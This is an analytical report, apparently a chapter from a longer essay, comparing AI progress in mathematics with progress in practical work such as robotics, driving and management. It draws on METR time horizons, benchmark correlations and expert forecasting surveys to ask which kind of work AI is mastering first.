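Most of these robots run on vision-language-action models. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from text and images. A person then steers a robot through a task by remote control, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and movements. The model learns to predict the movements from the images, the joint positions and an instruction such as "fold the towel". π0.7 predicts 50 movements at a time, or one second of motion on most of its robots, and makes a new prediction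 before the robot has carried them all out.

Robot developers have no equivalent of the internet text that language models learned from. Each training example requires a robot and an operator, or a realistic enough simulation. For its π0.5 model, Physical Intelligence had about 400 hours of recordings from the type of mobile robot it was testing, which is about 50 eight-hour days for one operator. According to the company's paper, 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, such as different robots and the web.

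The amount of demonstration data needed varies with the task. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used 6.5 hours of demonstrations for folding clothes and 16 minutes for picking up fruit. It tested both tasks with the same objects used in training. A robot can still fail when the sock or the lighting is different. Holson estimates that each step towards coping with such changes takes about ten times as much data.

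Developers have found ways to get more out of the training data they have. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on failed and clumsy attempts as well as good ones, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. When they run the model, they ask for a fast, top-quality attempt with no mistakes. Without the labels, adding poor recordings could make the model worse.

Physical Intelligence attributes Moravec's paradox to a shortage of data, and Figure's test provides good evidence for this. Figure trained two models of the same design on the same recordings of the three chores. One had already learned from Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday things, and it succeeded 56% of the time. The other hadn't, and it succeeded 9% of the time.

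But Index is enormous, and Figure says it grows by 35 minutes of video every second, or 400 hours in under 12 minutes. People learn to make a bed after seeing far less, although they also have years of practice at handling things. So Erdil may still be right that the brain has better algorithms for physical skills, even if more data can make up for much of the difference.

### What simulation and video can replace

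So far, simulation has a clearer role in testing robots than in replacing their real-world practice. *X2Real* (2026) explains that in a real test, somebody has to set up the scene, watch for danger, judge the result and put everything back. *RoboLab* (2026) offers 120 simulated household tasks, and models' scores on them correlate with their results on real robots. However, *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that even very detailed simulators differ from reality in appearance and physics. If a simulated towel bends slightly wrongly, the error may not change which model ranks first, but it could teach a robot the wrong grip.

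AI-generated video can also help test robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a model that takes a photograph of a scene and a robot's planned movements, then generates a video of what would happen. GPT-5 watched the videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded. For six robot models, each with the same 90 starting scenes, the predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. That's impressive, though six models are a small sample.

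Robots can learn from videos of people in thousands of homes, but the videos don't record how hard a hand presses, and a human hand differs from a gripper. Figure still had to add separate data for each chore. The missing sense of touch may matter less than experts expected. Holson assumed that spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence's robots do it without any. Their model has learned to judge the pressure from wrist-camera images of the knife bending and the bread squashing.

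### Driverless taxis

Driving is the strongest evidence that machines can already do some routine physical work. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis. It completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By then it operated in 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*).

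Waymo also has to report its collisions to California's regulator. From July to September, it reported 201 in 33.3 million miles, or one every 166,000 miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters. The regulator counts any contact, however minor, while human drivers don't report most scrapes, so we can't use the figure to judge whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

Waymo's cars still need human help. Remote staff helped a stopped car about four times per 100 rides, or about once every 200 miles. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, and its cars drove nearly half their miles that quarter without a passenger. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that federal agencies have investigated how the cars behave around school buses, and that stalled cars in San Francisco have occasionally needed the police or fire brigade.

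Waymo is also still small next to Uber. When Waymo reached 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024, Uber was providing that many every half hour. But Waymo may already be affecting drivers' work. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reported an analysis of Los Angeles that found ride-hailing drivers have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. Other things also changed in those years, however.

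Holson points out that Waymo's self-driving cars were on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Some other riders could earlier, but most of those years went into making a working demonstration reliable. Home robots may be near the start of the same process.

Driving is also an unusual physical skill because it requires excellent perception and good guesses about what other people will do, but the car only has to steer, speed up and slow down without touching anything. Driverless taxis are therefore strong evidence that machines can learn to see and move in public places, but little evidence that they can learn to fold a shirt. Driving is a recent human skill that relies on old abilities, so it is hard to place in an argument about evolutionary age.

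### The jobs in a restaurant

Restaurants automated some physical work long before these models existed. Fryers control their own temperature, and other machines wash dishes and pour drinks. People mostly do what the machines don't, such as loading, assembling, carrying and cleaning.

Robots have now done some routine physical tasks too. π0.7 can make espresso and change a bin bag, and an earlier Figure model unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. These were developers' own tests and demonstrations, not shifts in a busy restaurant. Nobody has shown a robot that can cover the grill at lunchtime, deal with a blocked drain and then help at the counter. Even clearing tables is a problem at current success rates. If a robot fully cleared 80% of tables, staff at a restaurant serving 200 tables a day would have to finish the other 40.

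A McDonald's should be easier for a robot than a private home, because the chain uses similar equipment and food everywhere and could reuse recordings from one kitchen in many others. Robots already do well in places that stay the same. At a BMW factory, Figure's earlier robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. But BMW put up extra safety barriers, and a crowded kitchen has little room for them. A Figure 03 costs business customers $89,000, with a minimum order of ten.

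An AI manager doesn't need a robot if it can direct human staff. Luna and Mona both did this, so weak robots can't explain their losses. The restaurant in the original remark should therefore count as a success for AI even if people do all the cooking.

An AI manager has no body, so the owner would still have to pay someone else to work the station that a manager like iamleppert usually covers.

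## Can progress in mathematics and practical work be measured on one scale?

Theorems, bank balances and folded towels have no common unit, so the results so far don't show how far practical work is behind mathematics. The most popular candidate is the time a skilled person would need for a task. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses this unit in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

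### How to estimate a time horizon

METR first times people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each agent, a fitted curve predicts the chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

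A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the values of t at which p is 50% and 80%. On METR's original tasks, β averaged about 0.6. With that slope, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% chance of finishing a five-hour task would have an 80% chance of finishing a one-hour task.

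Human time is meant to measure how hard a task is. The agent usually finishes much faster. The people in the trials know little about the task beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less time.

The estimates are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for the best models. According to METR (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in the current collection take people eight hours or more, and only five of those 31 have human times that were measured rather than estimated. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. Two months later, METR (2026) reported that correcting an error had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is small compared with that uncertainty. In May, METR added an early version of Claude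 Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### How the fields compared in 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of work, using published scores on nine benchmarks and estimates of how long their tasks take people. Horizons for contest mathematics, science questions and software ranged from 50 minutes to 200 or more, and doubled every two to six months. On a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, the horizon doubled about every three months.

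On computer-use tasks, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast, which put computer use roughly two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks were part of the problem. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, found them in more than 75% of the failures it examined.

A June 2026 full-completion score of 20.6% on the newer OSWorld 2.0 would imply a 50% horizon of about 20 minutes if every workflow took the median time of 1.6 hours and β were 0.6. The horizon was around two minutes in March 2025, so it would have doubled every four or five months. The two benchmarks differ too much for this to be more than a plausibility check, but it gives no sign that progress in computer use has stalled.

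Driving improved more slowly. METR counted an hour of driving without a human taking over as success at an hour-long task, and found that the horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled about every 20 months. Waymo was probably far ahead. In the summer of 2026, its cars needed remote help about once every 200 miles. At METR's assumed city speed of 30 miles an hour, that is once every 6.7 hours, which corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 4.6 hours. This figure probably overstates Waymo's performance, because a stopped car that needs advice is a milder failure than a driver having to grab the wheel.

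The evidence on handling objects is thinner. METR included 18 simulated robot tasks from RLBench but lacked the task-by-task results needed to test whether longer tasks are harder for robots. METR (2026) later put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

The mathematical figures also have weaknesses. They cover contest-style problems rather than research, and the human times for one benchmark came from a single METR researcher, Thomas Kwa, who timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right.

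### Fixed and growing delays

Whether practical work stays two years behind mathematics depends on how fast each horizon doubles. If the horizon is 128 minutes in mathematics and two minutes in some kind of practical work, the practical horizon must double six times to reach 128 minutes (2 × 2⁶ = 128). In the table, the mathematics horizon doubles every four months, and two rates are compared for practical work.

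| Horizon | Mathematics reaches it after | Practical work, doubling every 4 months | Delay | Practical work, doubling every 20 months | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 minutes | 0 months | 24 months | 24 months | 120 months | 120 months |
| 256 minutes | 4 months | 28 months | 24 months | 140 months | 136 months |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 12 months | 36 months | 24 months | 180 months | 168 months |

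If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles equally fast in mathematics and practical work, practical work always lags by two years. If the doubling time for practical work is 20 months, as in METR's figures for Tesla, the delay starts at ten years and grows by 16 months with every doubling. If it is three months, practical work would catch up with mathematics after six years.

We don't know which case applies to management. METR had too few fields with short horizons to tell whether such fields tend to catch up or stagnate. In mathematics, horizons are still growing quickly. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a doubling time of about 75 days on mathematical programming puzzles, and METR found 89 days for its software tasks since 2024. *Think Fast* (2026), which tested models without letting them write out their reasoning, found doubling times between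 246 and 387 days for different kinds of task, but those differences may be noise. Nobody has published a comparable doubling time for running a business.

### Is an hour equally hard everywhere?

Human time works as a common unit only if longer tasks are harder for AI, and by about the same amount in each field. Even within software, the first condition doesn't quite hold. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

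If computer use has a similar flat stretch, agents could get much of the way from two-minute to two-hour tasks with little real improvement, and the two-year delay would overstate the difficulty. But any field could have another flat or steep stretch at longer task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian also suspect that the time a task takes a human may not be the best scale for robots.

Task length works even less well as a unit for ordinary office work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI answers to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American jobs, including management. An answer succeeded if a manager could use it without edits, and 60% did. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points.

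Because the curve is so flat, a small change in success rate means a large change in time horizon. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from 60% to 70%. At the slope Mertens and colleagues found, that rise is equivalent to handling tasks 43 times as long. Over 15 months, this gives a doubling time close to the 2.7 months they report. On METR's software tasks, where success falls much faster with length, the same rise would be equivalent to handling tasks only 1.7 times as long.

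Office work therefore appears to have about the same doubling time as mathematics, but the similarity means very little, because success on office tasks depends only weakly on how long they take people. METR excluded benchmarks where the slope of this relationship fell below a minimum. The slope for office tasks is about a third of that minimum, so METR would probably have excluded them too.

The time a task takes a human is hard to define for both elite mathematics and everyday management. Nobody could time people proving the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had proved it. Managing a shop for three months takes three months whether the manager is good or bad, so the duration doesn't measure difficulty. Video length has a similar problem as a measure of how hard it is to answer questions about a video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two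 minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length.

METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could easily divide them up. A year of running a shop is partly like that, since each day brings another order and another rota. But cash, stock and the staff's goodwill carry over from one day to the next, so the year is more than 365 one-day tasks. METR's collection has no tasks that require repeated dealings with a person, which take up much of a manager's day.

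### Do abilities rise together?

Another approach is to check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some of this correlation comes from including models released years apart, because a much newer model beats an old one at almost anything.

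Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for a common factor in models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then repeats the search on the remaining variation. The first sum accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight. Models that did better on graduate-level science questions usually also did better at programming and mathematics.

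The second sum was only borderline significant, but it separated practical work from mathematics. Simulated office work and computer use had positive weights, while FrontierMath Tier 4 had a negative one. Claude models scored highest on it and GPT-5 lowest. Epoch sees this as weak evidence that AI companies have to work on each ability separately, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. That choice should have mattered less if a single underlying ability determined performance on every task.

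The difference may have been temporary. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), two recent Claude models had mathematics scores within one point of their general scores. Six months later, another version of Claude supplied key steps in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

None of the benchmarks weighted most heavily in either sum involves managing a real operation. The closest are The Agent Company, which simulates office work at a software firm, and the Factorio Learning Environment, which uses a video game about building factories. The common factor is good evidence that computer-based skills improve together, but little evidence of whether an agent can keep a café profitable or deal with an employee who is always late.

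Even with a perfect correlation, we wouldn't know how long the delay is. In the example with equal doubling times, every new model would be better than the last at both mathematics and practical work, so the models would rank in the same order on both, but practical work would still be two years behind. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns that both are scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general score, so they can't show which field has improved faster in the long run.

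### Different standards of success

People often judge mathematics by the best of many attempts but management by average conduct over months, which makes the gap look wider than the difference in ability. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6 in both fields. It would have a 1% chance of success on tasks of about 200 hours, which may be the relevant figure for a mathematician who can keep retrying. It would have a 99% chance only on tasks of about 18 seconds, which may be the relevant figure for an owner who needs almost every decision to be right. Comparing those two figures would make the model seem about 40,000 times as capable in mathematics, even though its ability is the same in both fields.

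The exact ratio isn't meaningful, because success rates may not follow the fitted curve at the extremes. METR says its data can't support any estimate at 99% reliability. But it also says some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%, so the standards do differ. Average conduct is the right standard for someone deciding whether to hire an AI manager. That standard introduces bias only when we use the results to compare underlying ability.

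Using different human standards for the two fields has the opposite effect, making the gap between them look smaller. In mathematics we compare AI with the best researchers, but in management we compare it with an ordinary employee. By the standards of an ordinary adult, AI was excellent at mathematics well before it helped prove famous theorems, so the gap would be larger if we held both fields to the same standard.

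Tests of practical work also tend to be easier than the work itself, which again narrows the measured gap. They usually give the agent clear instructions and score the result automatically. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. Comparing an agent with a new employee is also too generous to the agent, because a shop manager already knows the suppliers and regular customers.

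### Unequal effort

AI companies have put more effort into work that is easy to test. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents with American occupations. Most of the tasks, mainly programming, were in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4%, or about 270, were in management, although they classed 88% of managers' work as digital.

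These counts don't directly measure how much the companies spend on mathematics, but the difference in cost between the Navier–Stokes proof and Andon Market's agent also suggests that they put unequal effort into mathematics and practical work. This makes the measured gap wider than it would be if they had tried equally hard in both fields.

But people also put more effort into tasks where progress is easier. Wang and colleagues think that benchmark designers favour tasks with clear instructions and quick, reliable scoring. If management tasks had these, companies would probably have worked on them more. Spending as much on management as on mathematics would close some of the gap, but companies would have to use part of that money to find out which management decisions had been good.

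## What order did forecasters predict, and how have they fared?

In 2016, machine learning researchers expected AI to master routine work first. Their combined forecast was that AI would fold laundry by about 2022, work in retail by 2031 and prove publishable theorems by about 2060. AI has since helped prove new theorems, while robots are still slow at folding towels. Some individual forecasters expected mathematics to come first, but most of them thought it would take longer than it did.

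### The expert surveys

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 1,634 authors from two leading conferences when AI would reach various milestones, and 352 replied. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. Only about 30 people answered each of the questions on laundry and theorems, so the exact years are unreliable.

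In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe two further rounds, with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. None of the three surveys asked about managing a shop, so retail sales is the closest occupation.

| Milestone | 50% date in 2016 survey | 50% date in 2023 survey | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee | About 2022 | By 2033 | Not met |
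| Do the job of a retail salesperson | 2031 | After 2031 | Not met |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest | About 2050 | By 2033 | Very probably met |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top journals, and choose which to prove | About 2060 | Between 2033 and 2047 | Partly met, since people still choose most of the important questions |
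| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input | Not asked | After 2047 | Nearly met, but people steered the work |

The ranges for 2023 combine several results. For all but six of 39 tasks, respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of success within ten years, though they predicted a later date for retail than the 2016 respondents had. They also gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A chart that appears to list the milestones from earliest to latest places that milestone after publishable theorems and before the Millennium problems. This order is consistent, because an AI could be better than every mathematician and still fail at a problem nobody has solved, but it suggests that experts thought solving a Millennium problem was very far off.

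The 2016 respondents expected AI to master retail work almost thirty years before research mathematics. By 2023, experts expected contest mathematics slightly before retail work, and research mathematics still after it. They had moved their date for the Putnam at least 16 years earlier and their date for publishable theorems at least 12 years earlier. They were correcting their mistake, but slowly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the date for outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the date for publishable theorems hardly changed.

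The 2023 survey also asked some respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They named computer and mathematical jobs 91 times and management jobs 49 times. The first category includes programmers and probably many of the respondents' own jobs, so these counts are only a rough guide to what they thought about mathematicians. Still, the counts are no evidence that respondents expected managers to be automated after mathematicians.

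### How the wording changed the dates

The surveys asked half of the respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the second produced later dates. In 2023, answers to the second implied that machines would outperform people at every task in 34 years, compared with 17 for the first. The wording affects the dates a lot but the order much less, because Grace and colleagues combined answers to both versions for every milestone.

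The surveys also presented retail sales as an occupation but laundry and theorems as tasks, which could affect the predicted order. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to outperform people at all tasks by 2047, but not to be able to take over all occupations until 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. If people give later dates whenever a question mentions occupations, asking about a salesperson's tasks instead would have put retail even further ahead of theorems in 2016, so the wording can't explain why the experts got the order wrong.

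### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

In 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano looked for events they would forecast differently because of their views of AI progress. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden leaps. One event they chose was AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

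Christiano first gave this a 4% chance, then went through ten past contests, found them easier for a machine than expected, and raised the estimate to 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Forecasters on the site Metaculus considered a stricter version of the question, which required the developer to release the AI publicly. They gave that about an 8% chance by 2025, with a median date of 2039.

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so his forecast was more accurate. But both had thought it unlikely, and one event can't settle their disagreement about how AI progresses. Christiano also gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and the 2025 systems failed on Problem 6.

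Christiano predicted the order well. In the same exchange, he thought a gold medal could come well before AI had a massive effect on the economy, and said he would be surprised only if the medal came very soon. Yudkowsky made the more general point that people can't reliably rule out an achievement more than about two years ahead. The Olympiad result, which came less than four years after the exchange, is a good example.

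### Forecasts for a Millennium Prize problem

Forecasts for the Millennium problems varied even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in 2025, a quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, though with people steering them. The sceptical quarter clearly did worse, but the more confident experts may still have expected a much later date, because their forecasts covered any time up to 2040.

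The same institute's experts also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they predicted a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% accuracy on the benchmark's undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and a 50% chance that it would reach 75% by 2030. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of the hardest tier, so it would presumably score above 75% on the easier problems.

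Other forecasters were too optimistic. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this forecast as false. McLau was off by about nine months and named the wrong models.

The most accurate forecast was a fictional scenario that the blogger L Rudolf L published in February 2025, and that a commenter later quoted under Hilton's essay, *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. In it, Google DeepMind solves a Millennium problem in 2025 or 2026, almost entirely with AI and with a huge amount of computing power. The proof has little immediate effect, apart from causing more existential crises among doctoral students in mathematics. The scenario named the wrong company, but it was about right on the date, the method and the small effect on everyday life. However,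 people are more likely to quote a scenario that has started to come true, so this is weaker evidence of foresight than a survey whose questions were fixed in advance.

The institute's forecasts for everyday work are much less specific. Its median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, which could be true whether or not AI can run a restaurant. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experts disagree about how far AI's reasoning skills in mathematics and programming will carry over to other work.

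### Does superhuman mathematics require general intelligence?

Some people expected no gap, because they thought AI would need general intelligence to be superhuman at mathematics. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025. He defined this as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant, such as Lean, as competently as he could. His forecast was wrong, but his definition implies that an AI that could prove theorems that well should also be able to manage a shop.

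The creator of one prediction market believed something similar until recently, and compared that view with the old belief that only a general intelligence could play chess like a grandmaster. The market is about whether AI will become superhuman at mathematics before general intelligence arrives. To qualify, AI has to solve any one-page problem that a team of Fields medallists could solve, at a competitive speed and cost. It doesn't have to choose good questions, which the rules treat as a separate skill.

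AI probably hasn't met that standard, since GPT-6 Astra solved only 2 of 68 open Erdős problems on a limited budget. But the belief behind it already looks doubtful. A version of Claude contributed key steps to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same year that another version couldn't run a gift shop at a profit. These were different models, and nobody has tried the stronger one in a shop, which weakens the comparison. However, earlier versions of Claude were also much better at contest problems than at handling late employees.

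### Bets that remain open

In 2022, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of language models, predicted five things that AI wouldn't be able to do in 2029, including working as a competent cook in any kitchen and turning any written proof into a form that a computer can check.

AI is closer to translating written proofs into formal code than to cooking. GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes, but the code didn't match the written argument, so this wasn't quite a translation. A robot running π0.7 needed step-by-step instructions to use an air fryer.

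Marcus later drew up a longer list with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the listed tasks by the end of 2025. Forecasts like this are about how many tasks AI completes, so they are little help in predicting which it will complete first.

Daniel Litt has a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI won't be able to write math papers on its own that are as good as the best of 2025. AI's theorems are now good enough. But Litt hasn't lost yet, because Alpöge steered the AI's work on the Riemann hypothesis and mathematicians are still struggling to read the result.

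### Cotra's paired forecasts

The best direct test comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR. On 14 January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she named two tasks in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for the harder one. She assumed the AI could spend roughly what a person would charge for the same work. She scored the forecasts on 13 August, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

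| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Score in August | Task with a 20% chance | Score in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish | Ambiguous, but done "in spirit" |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a typical wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
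| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* after some practice | Not done |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel from one paragraph | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, of very high quality | Not done |

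The party included finding a date, sending invitations, tracking replies, and ordering food and decorations within a budget. The wedding also included a venue, negotiations with caterers and photographers, a seating plan and a schedule of toasts. Both are on the second step of the management scale, organising an event, so even the wedding is much easier than running a restaurant for a year.

Cotra gave pairs of tasks equal probabilities, predicting that AI would achieve both at about the same time. One pair was a party that many parents organise and a problem that defeats most of the world's best school mathematicians. Another was a wedding, which couples with no experience often plan themselves, and a paper for a top journal. She expected AI to be far ahead in mathematics by human standards, and it did even better in mathematics than she predicted.

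Several systems scored 42 out of 42 at the Olympiad in July 2026. Cotra initially decided that AI could now produce the paper too, because AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. When she said so on X, several people objected that an agent couldn't explain its research well enough to write the paper by itself. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she accepted that this made the forecast ambiguous, but said she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

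The objection is reasonable on the exact wording, which required a paper written from scratch. The proofs of Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, which came after Cotra's August scoring, removed any doubt about whether the mathematics could be good enough. They didn't settle the dispute, because the main complaint about both was that people couldn't follow them. Cotra had anticipated this in a footnote, where she said AI still wrote so poorly that it might not complete the task by the end of the year.

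The two AI models gave different answers about the party. Fable's answer was that an agent had probably organised one somewhere without anybody publishing it, and Sol's was that an agent probably had not. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. She found this odd, because AI seemed to have every skill the job required, but she suspected that setting up the agent might take more trouble and money than a party is worth. She found it easier to decide that AI had not yet planned an entire wedding, because there is plenty of demand for such a service and she was confident she would have heard of the first one.

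Her probabilities also imply that the result was unlikely. An AI that can write a top paper can presumably solve the Olympiad problem, so she in effect gave AI about a 20% chance of doing both mathematics tasks. She also gave it about a 20% chance of doing neither logistics task, since an AI that can't organise a party can't organise a wedding. If progress in the two fields were unrelated, the chance of both outcomes would be 20% × 20% = 4%, and it would be even lower if a good year for AI helps in both.

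But this depends on the two disputed scores. The chance of the mathematics result rises to 60% if the paper doesn't count, and the chance of the logistics result also rises to 60% if an agent has organised a party. With both changes, the combined chance is 36%, so the results wouldn't be surprising. The forecasts run until 31 December, so an agent could still organise a party in time.

Cotra concluded that mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts and logistics roughly on track. In her earlier forecasts for 2025, she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to about 24% a week after she made her prediction. She also pointed out that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. If so, her list may overstate AI's ability in every field, and the messier parts of a manager's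 job would be further off than the wedding task.

### Hilton and Erdil on the longer term

In 2025, Hilton called vastly superhuman mathematics a serious possibility within four to eight years, or by 2029 to 2033. Hilton also doubted that AI would be automating more than a few percent of the economy by 2033, because answers in most other work are harder to check. Hilton assumed that AI wouldn't greatly speed up AI research and that no catastrophe or coordinated slowdown would interrupt progress.

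The prediction about mathematics hasn't come true yet. Today's systems have solved a few problems that would probably take a mathematician more than ten years, but they needed days or weeks rather than the couple of hours in Hilton's definition, and they still fail on many others. One commenter on Hilton's essay was willing to bet, at a probability of at least 50%, that superhuman AI mathematicians would exist by the end of 2026. That bet would probably lose under Hilton's definition, though it might win under a looser one.

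It is too early to judge the economic half of the prediction. Hilton supported it with a calculation in which AI companies' revenue starts at around 0.01% of world output and grows tenfold every four years (78% a year), reaching about 1% by 2033. Cotra expected much faster growth in the short run, with the revenue of three leading companies rising 3.6-fold, from $30.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $110 billion a year later. A few years of growth like that would push revenue well above Hilton's extrapolation, even if AI still couldn't manage a café.

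In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, around 2045, and about a 30% chance that it could within ten. The main calculation estimated when the yearly revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would reach $20 trillion, a rough estimate of what the world pays people each year for work they could do remotely. Steady exponential growth would take seven or eight years to get there and growth by a constant amount would take centuries, and Erdil chose a curve in between.

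Agents' trouble with prices and orders is consistent with this long timeline, and so is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Erdil's date is for when AI automates the last remote job, and mathematical research is remote work that could be automated earlier. AI could do all of the world's mathematics by 2030 and the forecast could still be right.

Erdil's cost forecast is easier to check. Because of Moravec's paradox, Erdil expected AI's advantage in speed and price to shrink as it took on more practical work. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but AI agents are less than ten times faster at long research tasks. Andon Market fits this pattern, since its AI manager cost about as much as the shop took in.

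### Which methods predicted the order?

Many forecasts predict only how fast AI will progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI development, and found that measurable progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Cotra found that milestones in 2026 were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. We can't infer from these averages, or from the revenue curves that Hilton and Erdil used, whether AI will master mathematics or management first.

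Surveys ask about each task separately, so they produce an order, but the 2016 order was badly wrong. The respondents may have judged difficulty by how hard the tasks are for people, which Moravec had warned against decades earlier. In 1998 he pictured AI as a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with theorem proving in the foothills and social interaction on the peaks. His picture had no dates, but it was a better guide to the order than the average forecast of several hundred experts in 2016.

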